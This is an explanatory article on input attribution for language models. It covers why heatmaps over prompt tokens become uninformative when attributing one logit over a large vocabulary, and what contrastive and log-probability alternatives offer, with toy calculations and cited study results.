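# Why input attribution becomes uninformative over large vocabularies, and the remedies

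## How a language model picks a token and how attribution scores its input

Input attribution is a family of methods for explaining a machine-learning model's output by scoring how much each piece of the input contributed to it. The pieces are pixels for an image classifier and tokens for a language model, where tokens are the words and parts of words that make up its input and output. Researchers usually show a language model's scores as a heatmap over the text, with the strongest colours on the tokens that contributed most, and use these heatmaps to debug models or explain predictions to users.

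Most of these methods were first used on classifiers, which choose one label from a fairly short list. A language model chooses from a far longer list each time it writes a token. Whether attribution is still informative for a language model depends on what the model computes when it picks a token and which part of that computation the method explains.

### From text to logits

A language model first splits the text into tokens from its vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens it can output. GPT-2, a 2019 model still used in many attribution experiments, has a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens. More recent open models such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3 have well over 100,000.

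For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers learned in training. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has an attention step and a feed-forward step. Attention moves information between positions. The model computes a weight for each earlier position, multiplies a vector from that position (its value vector) by the weight, and adds up the results. The feed-forward step transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the vector at the final position contains the information from the prompt that the model uses to choose the next token. This vector is the final hidden state, $h$.

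The model also has an output vector for every token $w$ in the vocabulary, the unembedding vector $u_w$. The logit of a token, its raw score, is the dot product of the two vectors (multiply them entry by entry and add up):

$$z_w = h \cdot u_w$$

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, and Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, both write this step as a single matrix multiplication, which produces the logits of the whole vocabulary at once. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. It exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum:

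$$p_w = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

The softmax denominator sums over the entire vocabulary, so a token's probability can rise because its own logit rose or because other logits fell. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit leaves them unchanged. A difference of 1 makes one token about 2.7 times as probable as the other. The model takes the most probable token, or draws one at random according to the probabilities, then appends it to the text and repeats the process.

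### The number that attribution explains

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines attribution for a function $F$ with many inputs and one output. An attribution lists each input's contribution to that output. A language model has one output for each token in its vocabulary, so we must first choose a number to explain, called the attributed score.

The natural score to explain for a classifier is that of the predicted class. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) drew saliency maps for the highest-scoring of 1,000 image classes. They used the score before softmax because, as they explained for a companion technique that generates a typical image of a class, the probability of a class can be raised just by lowering the scores of the others.

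Work on language models inherited the habit, and usually attributes the logit of the token that the model produced, or sometimes the logarithm of its probability. Liu and colleagues reviewed earlier gradient-based methods and found that all of them attribute a single number of this kind. The formulas below don't require that choice, and would work unchanged with a difference between two logits.

### The standard methods

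Below, $x_i$ is the embedding of the $i$-th input token, $F(x)$ is the attributed score for the whole input, and $S_i$ is the score the method gives token $i$.

The simplest methods use the gradient, the rate at which $F$ changes as one nudges each entry of an embedding. The gradient norm adds up the sizes of these rates:

$$S_i = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} F(x) \rVert_1$$

A token gets a high attribution if a small change to its embedding would change the attributed score a lot. Simonyan and colleagues justify this by approximating the network near the input with a linear function whose coefficients are the gradient. Taking the gradient's norm discards the signs, so the attribution does not distinguish evidence for the output from evidence against it.

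Gradient times input keeps the sign:

$$S_i = \nabla_{x_i} F(x) \cdot x_i$$

In a linear model, this would be exactly the token's share of the output, its coefficient times its value. Deep networks are far from linear and their gradients are noisy, and the method does badly in several of the tests described below.

Erasure skips the gradient. It removes the token, or sets its embedding to zero, and runs the model again:

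$$S_i = F(x) - F(x_{\neg i})$$

The score is the amount by which $F$ falls when the token is missing. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied this idea to sentiment classifiers, using the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Words like "masterpiece" and "dreadful" scored highest. Some words had negative scores. For example, one review described a film as flat apart from a "revelatory" performance, and removing "revelatory" brought the classifier closer to the correct label, which was negative.

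Erasure is easy to understand, but it requires running the model again for every token, and its scores need not add up to the output. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the function $x_1x_2x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4. The output is 24, and zeroing any one input brings it to 0, so each input scores 24 and the scores total 72.

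Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, repairs a particular fault of plain gradients. Their example is a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient method gives $x$ no credit for an output that $x$ alone produced. Their remedy is to start from a neutral baseline $x'$ (for text, it could be all-zero embeddings), move in a straight line to the real input, and accumulate the gradients along the way:

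$$S_i = (x_i - x_i') \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The input's score is therefore 2 × ½ = 1, the full change in the output. In general, the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. The method needs between 20 and 300 gradient computations, and its result depends on the baseline.

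Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the output. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the attributed score as a fixed amount of "relevance" and pass it down, layer by layer, until it reaches the input. In a linear layer the rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}} R_j$$

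where $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to unit $j$ in the layer above, and $R$ is relevance. A unit that supplied three quarters of a sum gets three quarters of that sum's relevance. The total stays constant from layer to layer, so the scores of the input tokens add up to $F(x)$, apart from whatever goes to the network's bias terms.

Transformers fit this rule poorly because attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, the attention weights and the value vectors, and computes the weights with a softmax. An earlier variant, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants, so no relevance flows through them. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) instead splits the relevance of each product equally between its two factors and uses a linear approximation for the softmax. A softmax over $N$ inputs gives $1/N$ to each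 even when all the inputs are zero. AttnLRP doesn't assign the relevance for this offset to any input, so the total relevance is no longer exactly constant. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) shows that a modified form of gradient times input gives the same result with only one backward pass.

With the equal split, relevance depends on how the multiplications are grouped, as You and colleagues show with the same product, 2 × 3 × 4. If the network computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$, the inputs get relevance 6, 6 and 12. If it computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$, they get 12, 6 and 6, even though the function and its output are the same. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and erasure avoid this problem because they depend only on the function, not on how the network computes it.

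### Faithfulness and plausibility

Different attribution methods give different scores for the same output, so we need a way to judge which is better. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two standards that researchers often conflate. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people.

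An explanation can be plausible without being at all faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system than without it, because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but the highlights would be unrelated to how the model reached its output. They therefore hold that human judgement and human-made labels of the right evidence can measure only plausibility.

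By that standard, some tests with "ground truth" are plausibility tests. Arras and colleagues checked whether attribution finds the subject of a sentence when a model chooses between the singular and plural forms of a verb. On Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, the subject was among the two top-scoring tokens in 88% of cases for AttnLRP and 37% for gradient times input, against about 24% for random scores. A model that gets the verb right very likely uses the subject, so this is decent evidence about the methods. But it depends on that assumption, and the ranking was not stable, since another method, ALTI-Logit, beat AttnLRP on GPT-2.

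Tests of faithfulness usually delete or mask input tokens in order of their scores and track how the output changes. If the scores are faithful, removing the top tokens first should change the output quickly, while removing the bottom ones first should hardly matter at the start. Achtibat et al. measured the area between the curves for these two orders, using next-word prediction on Wikipedia text with LLaMa 2-7b. AttnLRP reached 10.93, CP-LRP 7.85 and Integrated Gradients 4.05. Gradient times input, at 0.18, was barely distinguishable from random scores. You et al. instead measured agreement with erasure on BERT classifiers and found that CP-LRP did better than AttnLRP.

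Testing attribution scores by removing tokens is unreliable partly because the resulting text is unlike anything the model saw in training. A common fix is to mask tokens at random, with probabilities based on the attribution scores. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, noticed that this favours methods whose scores are high on average, because they leave more of the text unmasked. When they made every method keep the same expected share of tokens, no method was consistently best at identifying tokens that suffice to preserve the output.

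Their test measures the change in the probabilities of all tokens, while the attribution method they propose with it explains the logit of only one. This difference matters for large vocabularies, because an input token that mainly shifts probability among the tokens the model did not choose would count in the test but could rightly get a low score from the method.

Perturbation also assumes that the model was using the prompt. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects that a large language model may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training, and that an altered prompt may trigger unrelated behaviour such as a refusal. The first objection seems less damaging, because if a heatmap credits certain tokens and masking them changes nothing, the heatmap was probably wrong, as the paper acknowledges. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026),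 a thesis, still treats validating faithfulness as an open problem, because every available test is a proxy and the proxies can disagree across tasks and models.

### One prompt, one token

*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) uses an example in which GPT-2 continues the prompt "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". The standard procedure takes the logit of "barking" as $F$, applies one of the methods above, and returns six scores, one for each prompt token. Those six scores have to account for everything that went into the choice, from the "-ing" ending to the fact that dogs bark.

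## Why one token choice contains several decisions

The choice of "barking" combines several decisions. Yin and Neubig, in the slides for their paper, list five: the part of speech, whether the word is an action verb, the verb's ending, whether the action is something dogs do, and whether it is something negative. Different words in the prompt provide evidence for different decisions. "Stop ... from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing". "Dog" makes barking more likely than crying. "Stop" suggests something a person would want to end, which fits barking better than walking.

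A word's single attribution score combines its contributions to all five decisions. Yin and Neubig argue that this is why heatmaps are less informative for language models than for classifiers. A sentiment classifier only has to separate good reviews from bad ones, so a high score for "dreadful" has only one interpretation. A high score for "from" could mean that it made a verb likely, made the "-ing" ending likely, or favoured this particular verb, and the heatmap looks the same in each case.

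The model computes all the logits at once, without working through the five questions one by one. The "decisions" are our way of sorting the tokens it could have written instead. For example, "bark" has the wrong ending, and "crying" is an odd thing for a dog to do.

### Number, tense and gender

Short grammatical words have the same problem. Suppose a model continues "Yesterday the children" with "were". The verb is in the past tense because of "Yesterday" and plural because of "children". Attributing the logit of "were" would probably give both words a positive score. A reader who knows English can work out which word accounts for the tense and which for the number, but the scores don't show this.

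Yin and Neubig take several examples from a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one word, with only one sentence in each pair being grammatical. One pair is "Tracy praises those lucky guys" and "Tracy praises those lucky guy". The noun must be plural because of "those", two words earlier. "Lucky", the word just before the noun, makes a noun likely but fits "guy" as well as "guys".

The nearest word can even be evidence for the wrong verb form. In "A sketch of lights doesn't appear", the verb is singular because "sketch" is singular, but "lights" favours "don't". "Lights" also completes the subject, which makes some kind of verb more likely to follow. A single score for "lights" would combine both effects, so it could be positive, negative or close to zero.

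For gender, their example is "Katherine can't help herself", where the alternative is "himself". "Katherine" is the evidence both for the feminine form and for "herself" over "themselves", so one word supports two decisions. In another example, "Truman had dreamed of" continues with "going". "Of" excludes past-tense forms such as "went", "got" and "took", but not "flying" or "becoming", and it would have been just as important if the model had written either of those.

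### A toy example

The table below uses invented numbers. We assume that only three of the prompt's six words affect the logits, and that each logit is the sum of their contributions.

| Input word | barking | crying | walking | bark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| dog | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| stop | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Logit** | **7** | **5** | **5** | **3** |

If these four tokens were the whole vocabulary, softmax would give "barking" a probability of about 78%, "crying" and "walking" just over 10% each, and "bark" about 1%.

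Attributing the logit of "barking" returns the first column, which gives "from" a score of 4, "dog" 2 and "stop" 1. These scores are accurate: they add up to 7, and erasing any of the three words would lower the logit by exactly that word's score. But they don't explain why the model chose "barking" over "crying". "From" adds 4 to both logits and "stop" adds 1 to both, so the whole gap of 2 comes from "dog", which the heatmap would show at half the strength of "from".

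If the model had written "crying" or "walking" instead, the top word would still have been "from", with a score of 4. So the most prominent part of the heatmap would be the same for all three outputs. The score explains why the model wrote "barking" and not "bark", since "from" is the only word that separates those two. That is useful to someone asking about the verb's ending, but nothing in the heatmap indicates that the ending is what the score explains.

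Real models are less tidy, but their logits do split up in a similar way. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, showed that the logits of nearly any current transformer can be written as

$$z = \sum_k z'_k + b$$

Here $z$ is the list of all logits, $z'_k$ lists input token $k$'s contribution to each logit, and $b$ collects the bias terms, which belong to no particular input token. For GPT-2, the contributions form a table like the one above, but with about 50,000 columns. Attributing the chosen token's logit uses only one of those columns.

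The split is exact, but it treats as fixed the attention weights and other quantities that the model computed from the full text. This matters for our prompt because "from" makes an "-ing" verb likely only when something like "stop" precedes it. After "The dog came from", we would expect a place. A table that assigns 4 to "from" therefore doesn't show that "from" might have contributed something quite different without "stop".

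### Why the preceding word scores highest

In the toy table, "from" gets the highest score by design, but Yin and Neubig found that methods such as gradient times input also usually give the highest score to the token immediately before the prediction. They attribute this to grammar. After "stop the dog from", most of the vocabulary would be ungrammatical, including bare verbs, past tenses, most adverbs and punctuation marks. "From" is largely responsible for excluding these tokens, and a larger vocabulary contains more of them. "Dog" and "stop" then mainly affect the choice among the grammatical tokens.

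More recent measurements confirm that the last few words tend to score highest, though grammar seems to be only part of the reason. *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva, 2025) used Integrated Gradients to attribute the loss on the actual next word in a chapter of *Harry Potter*, mainly in models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. In contexts of up to 736 words, the important words clustered sharply at the end, with a second peak at the beginning. They also tended to reflect grammatical features more than meaning, as Yin and Neubig's explanation predicts. The early peak depended somewhat on the attribution method. In one model, Mamba-1.4B, it was missing under Integrated Gradients but appeared under two other methods.

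Such averages are hard to interpret because certain kinds of words tend to occur in certain places. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, avoided this problem by sliding a ten-word window over each text, so that every word appeared once in every position. They tested GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B with a method related to Integrated Gradients that measures importance at each layer. Function words such as "the" and "of" showed a stronger bias towards recent positions than nouns and verbs did, which again fits the grammatical explanation. But when they shuffled the words of a story, the average importance of each position hardly changed (the correlations were above 0.99), even though shuffled text has little grammar to follow.

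Their most striking result is that nearly all the importance in the final layer fell on the immediately preceding token. This is less informative than it looks, because the final hidden state is the vector at that position, so the result follows almost by construction. The early layers are closer to ordinary input attribution, and there the last two of the ten words received roughly 30–40% of the importance, compared with 20% if every position had counted equally.

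The architecture helps explain why the pattern survives shuffling. Each transformer layer adds its result to the vector it received instead of replacing it (a residual connection). This gives the last token's embedding a direct path to the final hidden state, whereas earlier tokens can reach it only through attention. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) works out the consequences for a network with random weights, where attention is close to uniform. The tenth position, for example, gives about a tenth of its attention to each of the first ten tokens. The direct path gives the last token an isolated spike of influence. The earliest tokens also have a large influence because they feed into every later position, and the middle tokens have the least. Gradients in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model, which had learned no grammar, matched this prediction with a rank correlation of 0.99.

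Training adds a lot to this, but the basic shape often remains. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, measured the gradient of the predicted token's probability in ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. Averaged over 1,000 texts of 256 tokens, the influence was often U-shaped, high for early and recent tokens and low in between. Their theory predicts that a stronger direct path shifts influence towards recent tokens. When they tested this by rescaling the attention steps in six models, the balance between early and recent tokens moved in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons. But these are averages over many texts, so they don't show how much of the score of "from" in a particular prompt is due to its position.

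Huang and Hahn (2025) make the clearest complaint about recency. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, they used attribution to find which input tokens determine particular parts of GPT-2's hidden states, and warned that their scores were "usually too concentrated at the most recent token". Mixing over the vocabulary cannot be the cause, because they attributed the similarity between two internal vectors, not the logit of an output token. Some of the concentration may also be correct, since about half of the parts they examined in one layer mostly encoded the last few tokens.

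So a high attribution to the last word doesn't by itself show that a heatmap has mixed several decisions together. Changing only the score being attributed, while keeping the model and method fixed, would give better evidence, as in Yin and Neubig's tests on grammatical sentences. Whatever its cause, the concentration on recent tokens is a practical problem, especially in long answers, where the model wrote those tokens itself and the user's prompt may receive only a small share of the attribution.

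### Unfaithful maps and uninformative maps

Two problems with heatmaps are easy to confuse. The map may be unfaithful, or it may be faithful but uninformative because it addresses a different question from the reader's.

There is plenty of evidence that attribution maps can be unfaithful. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), raw attention weights are easy to draw as heatmaps, but researchers generally regard them as unfaithful explanations. Liu and colleagues compared their own methods with established gradient-based ones by deleting tokens, and the established methods did worse in 10 of 12 settings (six models on two datasets).

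Oh and Schuler used their decomposition to define a new importance score, which measures how much the log-probability of the next word falls when they subtract a token's contribution from the logits. On a small model, OPT-125M, this score correlated only weakly with both attention weights and gradient norms. The measures define importance differently, so the weak correlation doesn't prove that any of them is wrong. But Oh and Schuler also identified a fault in gradient norms. When the model is almost certain of the next token, the gradient of its log-probability is close to zero, so every input token looks unimportant.

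A better attribution method could fix faults like these, but not the problem in the toy example, where the attribution is already exact. Deletion tests would not reveal that problem either, because removing "from" does lower the logit of "barking" more than removing "dog" or "stop". The heatmap fails to explain the choice of "barking" over "crying" because the logit of "barking" is the wrong number to attribute, so any faithful method would produce the same unhelpful heatmap.

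Yin and Neubig's argument is about uninformative maps of this kind. Confusing the two complaints can lead to the wrong fix. Someone who expects the heatmap to highlight "dog", and sees "from" highlighted instead, may conclude that the method is broken and look for one that highlights "dog". The new heatmap would look more sensible, but it would explain the logit of "barking" less faithfully than the old one.

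## Why the mixing grows with the number of possible outputs

Adding 50,000 more columns to the toy table wouldn't change the scores for the logit of "barking" (4 for "from", 2 for "dog" and 1 for "stop"), because this logit doesn't depend on any other token's logit. But a logit map leaves out more as the vocabulary grows. With two possible outputs, a reader can only be asking why the model preferred one to the other. There are 49,999 such comparisons for every token the model writes when it has 50,000 possible outputs, and the map gives the same set of scores for all of them.

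Scores based on probabilities depend on the rest of the vocabulary, in very different ways for different methods, because each method's score measures something different.

### What a logit leaves undetermined

Softmax probabilities depend only on differences between logits. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, turned this fact into an objection to attributing logits. Take a model with logits $z_w(x)$, choose any function $g(x)$ of the input, and build a second model that adds it to every logit:

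$$\tilde z_w(x) = z_w(x) + g(x)$$

Suppose we add the same function $g(x)$ to every logit of a model. In the softmax, this multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by $e^{g(x)}$, which cancels, so the new model gives the same probabilities as the original for every input. But the gradients of their logits differ by $\nabla g$, and $g$ can be any differentiable function.

For example, suppose we add 10 to every entry in the "stop" row of the toy table. The probability of "barking" is still 78%, and the model would write the same text, but the logit map now gives "from" 4, "dog" 2 and "stop" 11. A language model's unembedding vectors allow the same kind of shift. Each logit is the dot product $h \cdot u_w$, so adding the same vector $c$ to every unembedding vector adds $h \cdot c$ to every logit.

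Lerma and Lucas demonstrated the problem on VGG19, an image classifier, in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023). They summed the activations in the top-left corner of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10, and added the result to every logit. They drew heatmaps with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network. The highlighted area in the logit heatmaps moved to the top-left corner of the picture, whether the class was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. The classifier's probabilities and their heatmaps didn't change. Further training wouldn't remove the shift, because the training loss depends only on the probabilities.

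That model was doctored, but a milder version can occur in any model, as Lerma and Lucas (2023) point out in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* If an input raises all logits at the same rate $K$, its logit gradient is $K$, which could be large, but its effect on every probability is zero. In the toy table, "from" comes close to this, since it adds 4 to three of the four tokens.

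Logit gradients usually look sensible, even though they can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret explain this by reading a logit as the logarithm, up to a constant, of a density that measures how typical the input is of the class. For "barking", the gradient would then show which changes make the prompt more typical of text that continues with "barking". They tested this on small images by training classifiers to make this implicit density fit the data better or worse. Gradients from the better-fitting models were better at identifying pixels that an ordinary classifier could do without, and gradients from the worse-fitting model were the worst. So a logit map may well contain information about the input. But features typical of one class can be just as typical of its rivals, and Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients to explain a classifier's choices.

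I think "meaningless" is too strong a word for an individual logit in everyday use. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to experiments that swap a model's internal activations between prompts, notes that the logit of the right answer often behaves much like its log-probability. The shift argument shows that this isn't guaranteed.

### The log-probability as an average of comparisons

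The natural alternative is to attribute the logarithm of the target's probability. Write $t$ for the target. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

$$\log p_t = z_t - \log \sum_v e^{z_v}$$

The gradient of the last term is the average of all the logit gradients, weighted by probability:

$$\nabla \log p_t = \nabla z_t - \sum_v p_v \nabla z_v$$

Because the probabilities add up to 1, we can replace $\nabla z_t$ by $\sum_v p_v \nabla z_t$ and combine the two sums. The term for the target itself is zero, which leaves

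$$\nabla \log p_t = \sum_{v \neq t} p_v \nabla (z_t - z_v)$$

Each term compares the target with one rival token and is weighted by that rival's probability. Anything that raises all logits equally cancels in every difference, so the shift problem disappears.

The rivals' probabilities add up to $1 - p_t$. If we take this factor out, the remaining weights add up to 1:

$$\nabla \log p_t = (1 - p_t) \Big( \nabla z_t - \sum_{v \neq t} \alpha_v \nabla z_v \Big), \qquad \alpha_v = \frac{p_v}{1 - p_t}$$

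Here $\alpha_v$ is the probability the model would give to $v$ if the target were excluded. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, proposed the expression in brackets as an explanation method for image classifiers and called it "weighted contrast". They also proved that it amounts to attributing the probability instead of the logit, so it takes only one backward pass however many classes there are. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that the expression in brackets is also the gradient of the log-odds, $\log \frac{p_t}{1 - p_t}$.

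Attributing the log-probability already contrasts the target with the whole vocabulary at once. This improves on attributing the logit, but it averages over all the comparisons. The average combines, for example, the comparison of "barking" with "bark", which concerns the verb's ending, and the comparison of "barking" with "crying", which concerns what dogs do.

In the toy model, each logit is a sum of contributions, so we can compute gradient times input by putting the contributions from the table into the formula. "Dog" adds 2 more to the logit of "barking" than to that of "crying", and 1 more than to that of "walking". "Crying" and "walking" each have a probability of 0.105, so "dog" scores 2 × 0.105 + 1 × 0.105 = 0.315. "Stop" separates "barking" only from "walking", by 1, so it scores 0.105. "From" separates "barking" only from "bark", by 4, but "bark" has a probability of just 0.014,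 so "from" scores 0.057.

The word with the highest logit attribution, "from", now ranks last. This order suits someone wondering why the model didn't write "crying" or "walking", but it would mislead someone interested in the verb's ending. "From" scores so low only because it has already made "bark" so improbable that the comparison with "bark" hardly affects the score.

### More tokens to rule out

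Erasure gives "from" a very different score. Without "from", "barking" and "bark" both have a logit of 3, and the probability of "barking" falls from 78% to 44%, a drop of 0.57 in log-probability. Erasing "dog" lowers the log-probability by 0.62 and erasing "stop" lowers it by 0.17, so the scores for "from" and "dog" are now almost equal.

*DeltaTrace* (2026) contains a formula that explains the difference. For a change of any size, the change in $\log p_t$ is again the change in the target's logit minus a weighted average of the changes in all the logits:

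$$\Delta \log p_t = \Delta z_t - \sum_v \frac{\ell_v}{\tau} \Delta z_v, \qquad \ell_v = \frac{p_v' - p_v}{\log p_v' - \log p_v}$$

Here $p_v$ and $p_v'$ are the probabilities before and after the change, and $\tau$ is the sum of all the $\ell_v$. Each $\ell_v$ is a kind of average of the two probabilities, so erasure weights a rival by its probability both in the real prompt and with the word missing. "Bark" has a probability of 1.4% in the real prompt and 44% without "from", and its weight is about 14%. Multiplying this weight by the difference of 4 gives the 0.57.

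We now add 100 tokens that no word in the prompt supports, each with a logit of 0. They could be punctuation marks, adverbs and past-tense verbs that would be ungrammatical after "stop the dog from". Together they get less than 7% of the probability, and "barking" still has 72%. The table compares the scores before and after.

| Attributed score | from (4 tokens) | dog (4 tokens) | stop (4 tokens) | from (104 tokens) | dog (104 tokens) | stop (104 tokens) |
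|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Logit minus the average of the other logits | 1.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 3.92 | 1.97 | 0.98 |
| Log-probability, gradient times input | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Log-odds, gradient times input | 0.25 | 1.40 | 0.47 | 1.15 | 1.55 | 0.60 |
| Log-probability, erasure | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 1.66 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

Under erasure, "from" now scores about twice as much as "dog", and three extra tokens would have been enough to put "from" first. The choice between "barking", "crying" and "walking" is unchanged, but there are more tokens for "from" to rule out, and together they take 69% of the probability when "from" is missing.

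The gradient of the log-probability moves in the same direction but more slowly. "Dog" still leads with 100 extra tokens, and "from" overtakes it only at 183. The gradient uses the probabilities in the real prompt, where most ungrammatical tokens have a probability near zero.

Subtracting the plain average of the other logits does worst of all. It also cancels any common shift, but it counts every token equally. With 104 tokens, the average rival is a token nobody would consider, and the scores are nearly the same as the logit's.

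Even for erasure, the mixing depends on how much probability the excluded tokens would take if the word were missing, rather than on the number of tokens itself. Adding 50,000 tokens with a logit of −6.2 for every prompt would give practically the same log-probability and log-odds rows as adding 100 tokens with a logit of 0, because the sum of the exponentials would be practically the same. The excluded tokens would usually take more probability in a larger vocabulary, so Yin and Neubig's explanation for the high scores of the preceding word, that it excludes most of the vocabulary, fits erasure of a log-probability best. It can't apply as directly to a single logit, whose formula contains no other tokens.

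### When the model is confident

The factor $1 - p_t$ shrinks the whole map as the output token's probability rises. It is 0.22 in the toy example and 0.01 for a token with a probability of 99%. This is mostly harmless within a single gradient map, since every input token's score shrinks by the same factor and heatmaps usually rescale their colours. But noise can easily obscure gradients close to zero, as Srinivas and Fleuret note. The factor also matters when we compare or add up maps for different output tokens, because the output tokens with the lowest probabilities will dominate.

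*Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of Meta's Llama-2 model, gives the example of a probability rising from 99% to 99.9999%, which requires a large change in the logits but adds only 0.01 to the log-probability. The log-odds rise from 4.6 to 13.8. Changes in plain probability are also hard to interpret because they depend on the starting probability. *How to use and interpret activation patching* gives the example of a model component that adds 2 to a logit, which could raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

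The best evidence for using log-odds comes from a related problem, tracing a model's answer to the training documents it learned from. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so they knew which documents were responsible for each answer. In one setting, a simple gradient method found 1% of the right documents with the usual log-probability loss and 35% with log-odds. When they also counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document, the method found all the right documents. On an independent benchmark, they removed the documents that the TRAK method ranked highest and retrained the model. Its accuracy on the facts in question fell by 8% when TRAK used the standard score and by 40% when it used log-odds.

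I don't expect gains like these for a heatmap of one output token. A training document contains many tokens that the model predicts with different confidence, so the factor changes their relative weights. A gradient heatmap for one token has only one factor, and removing it doesn't change the ranking of the input tokens.

### How much the attributed score matters in practice

In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) measured how much the choice of score changes the ranking of the prompt tokens. Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to OLMoE-1B-7B, a model that sends each token through a few of its many "expert" subnetworks, using 120 short factual questions. The experiment varied only the attributed score and kept the model, prompts and output tokens the same.

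| Scores compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

So two researchers who both say they "explained the output" with the same method could easily disagree on half of the five most important tokens.

In the last row, the log-probability and the probability agree less with each other than either does with the logit. This is surprising because the gradient of $p_t$ is $p_t$ times the gradient of $\log p_t$, so the two give exactly the same ranking at any single point. They probably differ here because the target's probability changes along the Integrated Gradients path, so the probability score gives more weight to the stretches where the target is already likely. In the four-token toy example, starting from logits of zero, "from"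 gets 33% of the total for the log-probability and 29% for the probability. With a plain gradient, it gets 12% for both.

Some of the disagreement could also be numerical error. Nguyen found that Integrated Gradients was unreliable on this model when the model chose its experts again at every step of the path. Even with 200 steps, the sum of the scores differed from the correct total by a median of 47%. The experiment shows that the rankings differ, but not which one is more useful. I would like to see it repeated on a model without experts, and with plain gradients as a check.

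### Text classifiers with two to eight classes

If the problem comes from the number of competing outputs, it should vanish when there is only one competitor, and Wang and Wang explain why. A classifier with a single output and two classes computes $p = 1/(1 + e^{-y})$, so its output $y$ is already the log-odds of one class against the other. For a classifier with two logits, attributing their difference is equivalent. In practice, attributing just one of the two logits usually works too, because training pushes them in opposite directions. The gradient of the training loss with respect to a logit is its probability minus 1 for the correct class, and just its probability for the other class. With two classes these gradients are equal and opposite, so the model learns to treat evidence for one class as evidence against the other.

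Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) ran the most thorough test on text in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*. They trained three sizes each of RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5, all older language models, on classification tasks. They then compared ordinary maps, which attribute the predicted class's logit, with contrastive maps, which attribute the difference between that logit and another class's logit. They computed the maps using LRP, gradient times input and the gradient norm.

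With two classes, positive and negative sentiment, the ordinary and contrastive maps were practically identical, with a correlation above 0.99 on both datasets tested with RoBERTa. The next tests used biographies of people in five medical occupations and encyclopedia articles about eight classes of animals. The table gives the rank correlations between the two kinds of map for the three sizes of each model.

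| Model | Five occupations | Eight animal classes |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.88–0.93 | 0.97–0.99 |
| GPT-2 | 0.74–0.78 | 0.70–0.86 |
| T5 | 0.38–0.62 | 0.54–0.79 |

The number of classes doesn't explain much here, because RoBERTa's maps were more alike with eight classes than with five. Perhaps birds and insects are easier to tell apart than nurses and physicians. The maps were also more alike when the model was more certain of its answer.

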